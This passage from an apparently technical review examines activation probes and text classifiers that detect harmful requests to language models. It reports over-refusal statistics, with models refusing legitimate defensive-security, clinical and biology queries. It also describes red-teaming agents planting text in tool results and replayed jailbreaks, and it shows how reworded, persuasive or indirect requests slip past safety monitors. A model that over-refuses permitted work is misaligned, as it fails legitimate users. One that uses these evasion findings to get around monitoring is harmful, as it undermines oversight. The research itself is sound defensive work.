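Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's in using two thresholds for the probe score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the higher one raise an alarm, and only those in between go to the larger model. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlapped. Its main weakness is that an attack with a probe score below the lower threshold never reaches the larger model. Lowering that threshold would catch more of these attacks but also send more harmless prompts to the larger model.

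Google drew on the findings for probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from prepared test sets, some of which used samples of user traffic, not from the deployed system.

### Labelling each step of a session

The results on sessions and chunks described earlier come from Iris Cyber Probe, a detector that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. Beam can work as an agent, running commands and using other tools. A long agent session may contain dozens of harmless steps and only a few harmful ones, and a probe trained on one label per session gets no direct information about which steps were harmful.

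The researchers therefore had a language model divide each session into chunks and label each chunk by answering a fixed series of policy questions. If a user asks for help stealing passwords and the model refuses, the labeling model marks the request as harmful and the refusal as harmless. In matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at finding harmful chunks. At one typical training setting, their partial AUROC was 0.90 for requests and 0.86 for the model's replies and actions, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for probes trained on session labels. Probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.94.

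About half of the 52,387 training sessions came from deployment and a third from automated red-teaming. The rest came from two data suppliers, Handshake and Gray Swan. In the red-teaming sessions, an AI agent pursued a goal such as stealing credentials. It could watch how the target model responded, return to an earlier point to try something else, or plant text in the target's tool results.

The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. At each token, it compresses an activation of 5,120 numbers to 64, then updates a memory of 128 numbers. Each number in the memory follows the rule

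new value = (1 − *g*) × old value + *g* × candidate

This resembles the running score described earlier, but *g* is not a constant. The network computes both *g* and the candidate from the current token, separately for each of the 128 numbers. If *g* stays at 0.01 through 100 tokens of routine output, 37% of the earlier value remains, while a constant of 0.5 would leave almost none of it. When the model refuses, the network can also set *g* close to 1, which replaces the old value and lets the harm score fall.

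The recurrent probe's memory helped more as the training set grew. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the probe did about as well as one that scored each token separately, but it was still improving at about a million chunks. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of its training data, possibly because a single set of weights benefits less from extra examples.

The table shows results on new sessions at the 5% setting, a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Kimi K3, the text classifier in the comparison, scored each chunk using its text and the preceding context.

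| Detector | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Iris detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, but part of that gap is due to Iris's higher false-positive rate on chunks. Iris still did better on partial AUROC, which compares the two over the same range of false-positive rates, scoring 0.88 against Kimi K3's 0.78. Most of Kimi K3's misses were in the monitored model's replies and actions, where it caught 68% of harmful content, compared with 85% of harmful requests. Iris caught more than 92% of both.

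The three detectors are nearly equal at this setting for an operator who only wants to know which sessions contain harm. Iris's advantage matters more to an operator who wants to stop a harmful step and let the rest of the session continue. Its advantage is also larger when false alarms must be rarer, and at the 1% setting Iris detected 80% of harmful sessions, compared with 65% for Kimi K3.

### One threshold on different data

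The 5.4% false-positive rate is an average over several kinds of session. Alfano and colleagues kept the same 5% setting and measured Iris separately on each source and on two outside collections, SWE-chat and CyberSecEval. SWE-chat contains coding sessions with real users. CyberSecEval contains single requests, some about attack techniques and some that are harmless but sound suspicious.

| Data | Harmful items detected | Harmless items flagged |
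|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat coding sessions | None in the set | 0.56% |
| Automated red-teaming sessions | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| CyberSecEval requests | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Deployment sessions | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Handshake sessions | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan sessions | 89.8% | 19.3% |

The highest false-positive rate is about 34 times the lowest. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, but even the rates for the two largest sources in the main test differ almost threefold. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary software might see false alarms in fewer than 1% of sessions, while an operator serving security researchers might see them in 10% or more.

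Iris flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in the deployment data than in the red-teaming data, yet it detected a smaller share of the harmful ones. Scores for harmful and harmless sessions overlap more in the deployment data, and moving the threshold can't remove that overlap. Testing only on synthetic attacks would therefore have made the probe look better than it was on deployment data.

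The SWE-chat result is encouraging because some of its sessions run to a million tokens, while the researchers cut their training sessions off at about 221,000. It shows that long sessions need not cause many false alarms, but not whether the probe still detects harm in them. In the red-teaming sessions, where the researchers could check this, every detector did worse on later chunks of a session. Iris still did best, although very few of these sessions were longer than 128,000 tokens.

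Text classifiers did slightly better than Iris on the CyberSecEval requests when false alarms had to be rare. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 detected 75.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate was about half of Iris's, and its detection rate was three percentage points lower. An isolated request gives a recurrent probe little earlier context to use, and it differs from the long sessions Iris was trained on.

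### Recorded attacks and running costs

Alfano and colleagues tested Iris against jailbreaks by replaying attacks from Shade, an automated Gray Swan agent that revises its attacks in response to the target's replies. Without monitoring, 8.27% of Shade's attempts on Beam succeeded. With monitoring, 0.56% succeeded without triggering an alarm by the end of the model's response, a reduction of about 93%. Most alarms came before the model began its answer.

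The improvement looks smaller when measured by how many harmful behaviours an attacker could still produce. Shade's attacks targeted 88 behaviours and succeeded at least once on 77. With Iris, 16 still had at least one unflagged success. This count may be a better guide to the remaining risk than the share of attempts, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. Shade's attacks had adapted to Beam's existing defences but not to the probe, since Shade had no feedback from Iris. An attacker who could see the alarms might find more ways around the probe.

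Iris also shows that a detector can slow a system down even when it needs little computation. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) with 64 simultaneous users and held back each generated token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. But the operator then pays for an extra GPU, and output per GPU falls by about 20% unless that GPU also does other work.

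### Probes at OpenAI and Claude's self-assessment

OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first stage of a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This system looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents, not misuse by customers, but it starts with a screen that takes little compute for much the same reason. Alfano and colleagues also describe a probe design that Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2026. It pools tokens with a form of attention in which older tokens gradually lose influence, and it learns from labels on whole turns of a conversation.

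Anthropic has introduced another way to reuse the guarded model's computation, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Because the system has already stored the model's intermediate results for the conversation, the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few tokens of output.

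At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both methods missed. They aren't directly comparable with the detection rates for Iris or the Gemini probes, which come from different data and labels.

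Self-assessment has some advantages over a probe. It needs no separate classifier trained on activations, its explanations can help a reviewer, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to improve as models improve. Since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But a false-positive rate of 1% is 20 times Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate, so self-assessment is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking them. It also runs only after Claude has responded, whereas a probe can stop a harmful reply partway through.

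## Whether the score tracks harm, wording or refusal

A probe could give a request a high score because the model's activations represent it as harmful, because it is worded like the harmful training examples, or because the model is about to refuse. Most benchmarks can't separate these explanations because their harmful prompts have a distinctive style and the model refuses nearly all of them. A probe that relied on harm, wording or refusal would do well on them.

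In use, a probe that relies on wording will miss harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing and flag harmless ones that are worded like harmful requests. A probe that tracks refusal can miss the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

### What each explanation predicts

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a probe's score as a mixture:

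score = *a* × *J* + *b* × *P* + noise

*J* is a judgment of the request, which may depend only on its wording, and *P* is the model's tendency to refuse it. Researchers can't determine *a* and *b* from the scores alone, because the features that make a request look harmful also tend to make the model refuse. They instead look for cases where the explanations predict different results.

| Test | If the score tracks harm | If it tracks wording | If it tracks refusal |
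|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the harmful part of a request but keep its structure | Score falls | Score stays high | Score falls if the model would now answer |
| Compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples | Probe does better | About equal | No clear prediction |
| Persuade the model to answer a harmful request | Score stays high | Depends on the new words | Score falls |
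| Use prompts that one model refuses and another answers | Both models' probes give similar scores | Both give similar scores | Each probe follows its own model |
| Train on more examples labelled for harm | Detection improves | Detection improves, up to the level of a good text classifier | Detection gets worse |

A probe's training labels help determine which information it uses. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the last token before the reply. One predicted whether the request was harmful, and the other whether the reply would be unsafe. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused, the request probe correctly gave a high score (0.998) and the reply probe correctly gave a low one (0.069).

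The reply probe predicted which harmful requests would get an unsafe reply, with an AUROC of 0.973. The activations therefore contain information about the reply before the model starts writing it. If a probe is trained on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, it could learn to detect either whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse it.

### Three tests for reliance on wording

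Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes rely mainly on wording. They trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. These probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on prompts from other datasets. They report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, but the largest drops were all on harmful prompts. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, and by 4 to 21 points on the harmless instructions in Dolly. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate, which ranged from 0% to 43%.

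Some of this drop may have come from a threshold that didn't suit the new data, rather than from ranking the prompts incorrectly. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca may also have learned to classify instructions as harmless, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15% of the prompts in AdvBench, which are all instructions.

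Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, to find out what the probes had learned. Naive Bayes had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on prompts from the training datasets, usually above 95%. Wording alone was enough to separate most of these datasets, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

In their next, more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of it as harmless. The phrasing seems to have mattered more than the subject. Some replacements may have been odd, though, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested changing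 "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

In the final test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Three of Schwarz's five probes flagged none of them, so this weakness depends on how researchers train the probe and set its threshold.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. Even with activations taken right after the first layer, when the model has done very little processing, accuracy was 94% to 98% on prompts from the training datasets. This suggests that success on these datasets doesn't require an understanding of harm.

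The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether prompts were safe. Three models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. This suggests that the models could identify harmful prompts and that the probes had missed the relevant information. But all four datasets were ordinary, so the result doesn't show that the models would have avoided the probes' mistakes on the altered prompts.

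*The Illusion of Intent* took the opposite approach and removed the words that best predicted the label. The AUROC of its probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, so they ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more than 90% of the time. Losing useful cues would only have lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, or chance, so the remaining text pushed the scores in the wrong direction.

### Comparing probes with text classifiers

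A probe that relied only on word counts should do no better than a classifier that uses those counts directly. XSTest is useful for this comparison because its harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested each probe on types of XSTest prompt left out of its training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier, which used short sequences of characters.

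The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a different collection that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Probes trained on XSTest had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 there, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts. Li and colleagues found a larger advantage on prompts from an outside source, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 for probes and 0.61 for a word-count classifier.

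Some evidence from individual layers also suggests that probes use more than obvious wording. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that probes separated harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones best in the early to middle layers. Separating harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes worked best in considerably later layers. The harder distinction seems to need more of the model's processing.

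Word counts are a weak baseline, however. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that appear in few prompts, but treats "malware" and "virus" as unrelated. A sentence-embedding classifier is a stronger baseline. It uses a small separate language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning, and fits an ordinary classifier to those numbers. If a probe does no better than this classifier, the guarded model's activations have added little beyond what a much smaller model can provide.

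### Latent Guard and its two token positions

Chat models receive each message in a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harm direction at the last token of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches either position.

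Zhao and colleagues studied a model's activations when it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the activations for answered harmful requests tended to lie near those for refused harmful requests. Just before the reply, they tended to lie near those for answered harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern.

The researchers also ran a causal test in which they asked the model, after each harmless instruction, whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering the activations along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

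The result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret because the researchers counted "No" answers as refusals, as they confirmed in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Steering towards refusal might therefore produce "No" directly, regardless of the model's judgment of harm.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) partly supports the separation between harm and refusal. In the GPT-OSS model, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16, or an angle of about 81 degrees. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments. A similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B disappeared when the steering was matched in size to a random control direction.

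Zhao and colleagues used the activations at the end of the instruction to build a detector called Latent Guard. At each layer, it computes the activation's cosine similarity to the average harmful activation and subtracts its similarity to the average harmless one. It averages these differences over all layers and flags the prompt if the result is at least zero. If the detector measures harm independently of refusal, it should keep working when new wording persuades a model to answer. On requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, Latent Guard's accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

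### Fifteen models and 2,248 reworded requests

Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 open chat models from four developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 activation-based detectors, made by combining different methods, training sets and the two token positions. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, all 38 had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The word-count classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98, so this test barely distinguished good detectors from each other.

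The main test used 2,248 existing requests, reworded to look more like the opposite class. It included 662 harmful requests with slang, misspellings or other surface changes, and 750 harmful requests with an argument that made them seem legitimate. Another 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests used jailbreak wording. The remaining 236 were harmless but contained one or two violent or criminal-sounding words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

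The table gives median AUROCs over the 15 models. The activation-based detectors in it all use the last token of the instruction.

| Detector | Training examples per class | AUROC on reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | 100 | 0.62 |
| Latent Guard, more data | 2,000 | 0.65 |
| Word-count classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 2,000 | 0.794 |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | 0.809 |
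| Llama Guard 3 | Trained separately | 0.811 |

The published Latent Guard did worse than the word-count classifier on every model. Latent Guard had far fewer training examples, but giving it the same number hardly helped. The linear probe did clearly better than the word-count classifier and about as well as the sentence-embedding classifier. It beat the embedding classifier by a statistically clear margin on three models and was clearly worse on one.

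Much of Latent Guard's weakness comes from its method, which makes poor use of the information in the activations. With 2,000 examples per class, averaging similarities over all layers, as Latent Guard does, gave an AUROC of 0.65. Projecting onto the difference of means at one layer raised it to 0.74, and learning the direction by logistic regression raised it to 0.81.

The problem is clear on the jailbreak prompts because the harmful and harmless requests had the same kind of wording. At its published threshold, Latent Guard missed 11% of the harmful requests on Gemma-3-12B but flagged 79% of the harmless ones. On Qwen3-32B, it flagged only 3% of the harmless requests but missed 80% of the harmful ones. Random guessing would give two error rates that sum to 100%. Latent Guard's summed to between 78% and 96% across the 15 models, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3.

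These results seem to conflict with the original study, where Latent Guard had a large advantage over Llama Guard 3 on persuasive requests. The threshold probably explains much of the difference. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, persuasive wording barely changed how well Llama Guard 3 ranked requests, but it pushed most of their scores below the threshold, so Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. Comparing the detectors at their default thresholds would make Llama Guard 3 look much worse at ranking requests than it is.

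### Prompts that one model refuses and another answers

A score can predict refusal without reflecting the model's own decision. Mishra and colleagues trained a word-count classifier, with no access to any model's activations, on the same 200 examples as the published Latent Guard. Among harmful prompts, the classifier's scores predicted which ones a given model would refuse with a median AUROC of 0.62. Some requests look more objectionable, and most models are more likely to refuse them.

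The researchers therefore compared pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each pair, they added the detector's AUROCs for separating refused from answered prompts on the two models, then subtracted 1. Suppose a detector gives each prompt the same score whichever model it monitors, and ranks prompts that model A refused above those A answered 70% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.7. Model B answered the prompts that A refused and refused the ones that A answered, so its AUROC is 0.3 and the result is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If the detector's scores instead tracked each model's own refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, the result would be 0.4.

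On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median result was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the model's probability of opening its reply with a typical refusal word. The score at the end of the instruction was therefore largely independent of the particular model's decision on whether to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues had claimed. The test can't rule out a tendency to refuse that all the models share, because such a tendency would also give a result near zero.

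The link to refusal also depended on the layer. Just before the reply, activations from the first 40% of the layers were about as independent of the model's decision whether to refuse as those at the end of the instruction. The link appeared between 40% and 50% of the way through the layers and grew stronger in later ones.

### The model's refusals as a baseline detector

The model's refusals already catch some harmful requests without extra computation, so they are a natural baseline for a detector. On the reworded requests, the median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues compared each detector with the refusals at the same false-positive rate.

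The published Latent Guard, applied at the end of the instruction, caught only 23% of harmful prompts. It did worse than the models' own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. The linear probe caught 31.5% and the sentence-embedding classifier 33%, roughly the same as the refusals. Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5%.

The same Latent Guard method, with the same training examples, caught 44% just before the reply. It did better than the refusals in 12 models and worse in none. The 44% and 32% are medians across the models, and the median gain within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points.

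This gain seems to come mostly from measuring the refusal decision more finely. A score can pick up cases where the model nearly refused, which can't be seen from whether the reply was a refusal. Detectors built to track refusal caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard at this position.

The gain can only come from harmful requests that the study counted as answered. Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the median model refused and 18% of those it answered. But the study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A language model classified 135 replies that contained none of these phrases, all to harmful requests, and labelled only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. Latent Guard's gain over the phrase list may therefore be larger than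 its gain over the model's actual behaviour.

Some of the flagged replies did comply fully, however. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 and judged three or four to be harmful answers, including a fake news alert about an earthquake in Tokyo. Reading more replies in full would show how much of the gain came from such cases.

The effect of extra training data also fits the refusal explanation. A linear probe reading activations just before the reply beat the refusals by a median of 8.2 points when trained on 100 examples per class. With 500 examples the gain was 3.2 points, and with 2,000 the probe did 2.5 points worse than the refusals. The extra labels described harm, so training on them made the probe rely less on the difference between refused and answered requests. If the probe's advantage with 100 examples had come from detecting harm, more labels should have helped.

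The same pattern held across all 38 detectors. Those with a result of 0.18 or less on the cross-model test gained at most 3 points over the refusals, while those with a result of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No detector had a result between 0.18 and 0.25. The correlation was weaker among detectors at the same token position, so the difference between the two positions accounts for much of the pattern.

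A harmless request for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay triggered false alarms from Latent Guard at different positions in two models. Llama-3-8B answered the request, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the end of the instruction, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the position just before the reply.

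### Where the probes did better

Probes were clearly better than the sentence-embedding classifier at detecting harmful requests framed with a persuasive argument. With 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe at the end of the instruction had an AUROC 0.11 higher on these prompts, and the difference was statistically clear in all 15 models. The activations evidently contained useful information that the embeddings lacked, but the probe needed many labelled examples to use it.

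The comparison with refusals also depends on the mix of prompts. The models refused only 4.7% of the persuasive requests, and most activation-based detectors caught more, up to 26% at the end of the instruction. The models refused 65% of the requests with slang, misspellings and similar changes, and most detectors at the end of the instruction caught a smaller share. An operator who expected mainly persuasion attacks would therefore have more reason to use a probe than the overall results suggest.

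When the threshold was set using only harmless requests with alarming words, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The embedding classifier and Llama Guard 3 each caught about 3 points more. The probes' training data included many similar harmless requests, but the embedding classifier was trained on the same data and didn't learn to pass them as reliably.

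That improvement came with many false positives on harmless requests in jailbreak wording. At the same threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59% of these requests, whereas the models refused 4%. The probe had become better at ignoring alarming words but still often flagged jailbreak wording as harmful.

The best detector in the study was Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe that compares a prompt with a written definition of harm and uses neither activations nor refusals. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the models' own false-positive rates, including about half of those the models answered. Jev isn't directly comparable to a probe, because TypeSafe charges for each prompt and hasn't disclosed the classifier's size. But its results show that the text contained enough information to catch much of the harm that the probes missed.

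All the activation-based detectors in the study used a single token position, so the results may not apply to detectors that combine evidence from many tokens, such as those built by Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. The thresholds are also imprecise, because a typical model refused only about 24 of the harmless prompts.

### Why detectors and refusals miss the same requests

A detector that doesn't track refusal can still miss the requests that the model answers if the detector and the model's refusals both depend on the same feature of the text. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) suggests that this feature is explicitness, or how openly a request states its aim. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Given eight attempts at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect ones at least once, 71 of the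 direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Two automated graders judged the answers against the original requests to test whether the indirect requests were simply less harmful. The model refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, both graders found at least one harmful answer.

The table shows the results for the indirect versions, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts.

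| Detector | Type | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |

The activation-based detectors were about three times as likely to flag a request Gemma refused as one it answered. Their AUROCs on the indirect requests were still 0.83 to 0.92, so an operator would see little sign of the problem from those scores. Text classifiers showed the same tendency without access to Gemma's activations, so tracking the refusal decision can't fully explain it.

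In Gemma, the projection onto the harm direction also fell as the wording became softer. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the average drop was 3.8 times the standard deviation of the projection among harmless prompts. This is evidence against the idea that the harm direction measures a request's aim regardless of its wording.

Karne tested the effect of explicitness more directly in Qwen3Guard, which is a language model. Adding the average difference between its activations on blunt and indirect requests raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%, with no change to the text. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. When the difference was computed only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, adding it still raised the share to 96%. Blunt phrasing alone could therefore make Qwen3Guard treat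 a request as unsafe, although Karne didn't repeat the experiment on the activation-based detectors.

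## False alarms on legitimate requests about dangerous topics

Everyday requests are an easy test of false positives. A request for a recipe differs from a request for malware in topic as well as purpose, so a detector that recognised only dangerous topics would pass. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measured how well probes separated 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench from harmless ones. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.94 when the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, but the probes on the base models reached only 0.67 to 0.84 when the harmless prompts sounded harmful.

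### Who gets the false alarms

Security staff write prompts that look dangerous as part of their job. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or only vaguely answered 12% of them. The rate was 44% for securing systems against attack, 34% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs. It was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest.

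Clinicians have to ask about overdoses and suicide. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, tests for unnecessary refusals with safe questions, such as one asking for the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. Refusals can be rare overall but still mainly affect these users. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused in only 10 of 610 mental health conversations, mostly in response to questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care.

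Content moderators paste hate speech and threats into prompts to classify them, so they mention the harmful words without using them against anyone. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that language models used for moderation still have trouble making this distinction and sometimes mislabel counterspeech (speech that responds to hate).

Biologists can face false alarms much more often than a service's average user. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. A user who asked only about biology would therefore have triggered the safeguards almost every time.

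An update in August cut these biology blocks by about 85%, which mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model. Anthropic blocks them on purpose because legitimate and harmful work in these fields can require the same steps. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, so the detector may be working as intended when the safeguards block a vaccine researcher.

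These examples involve model refusals and complete safeguard systems, so they show who is likely to be affected but don't measure the error rates of activation probes.

### Topic, action and authorization

An analyst who wants to remove a piece of malware might ask how it survives a reboot. Someone else might ask for help hiding the same malware from antivirus software, which is a different action on the same topic. Identical requests can also differ in authorization, because the request to hide the malware might come from a criminal or from a security tester whose client has agreed to a simulated attack.

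A model's activations depend on the text it has processed, so they can contain the topic and, if the user states it clearly, the requested action, but not whether the user really has permission. If an authorized tester and a criminal send the same text in the same context, the activations are the same, and so is the probe's score. Even with better training, the detector must flag both or neither, so its detection rate and false-positive rate are equal for that text.

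Schwarz writes the correct label, harmful or harmless, as *H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*), where *T* is the text, *I* is the user's intent, and *C* is the context, which includes the user's role, target and authorization. The probe receives only *T*, which may contain clues about *I* and *C*.

In the competition prompts, claims of authorization may have made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or gave a similar justification, and 11.6% of the others. People may be more likely to justify sensitive requests, which could explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models may associate these claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often make them falsely.

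### The matched-pair test

Schwarz tested whether probes can separate requests that share a topic but ask for different actions. Language models drafted pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. In each pair, one request was harmful, meaning that fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm, and the other asked for legitimate work, such as analysis, moderation or authorized defence. The 450 accepted pairs form four sets, and the main set has 70 pairs.

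Each of the five probes uses the difference between the mean max-pooled activations from one layer for 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz applied each probe unchanged to the matched pairs, using the earlier threshold, which catches about 95% of AdvBench prompts. In the table, the "standard test" compares other AdvBench prompts with XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged |
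|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. The Llama probe flagged 139 of the 140 requests, and 70 of those (50.4%) were harmful, compared with 50% if it had flagged everything. But it flagged none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a developer who checked for false positives only with XSTest would have missed the problem.

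The difference is probably due in part to subject matter, as many of XSTest's harmless prompts use alarming words about innocent subjects, while the harmless partners are about the dangerous subject itself. On every model, the middle 80% of the partners' scores lay entirely above the middle 80% of the XSTest scores. Length may also have contributed, because requests in the main set have 20 to 38 words each while XSTest's are short, and adding tokens can change a max-pooled activation whatever the topic.

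Results were similar on the other three sets, where the unchanged thresholds caught 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and flagged 47% to 100% of the harmless ones.

### Why ranking the pairs correctly isn't enough

The probes usually scored the harmful request higher than its partner. The Llama probe did so in 58 of the 70 pairs, and three of the others each did so in 65. This doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, as an invented example with three pairs shows.

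| Topic | Score of harmful request | Score of harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
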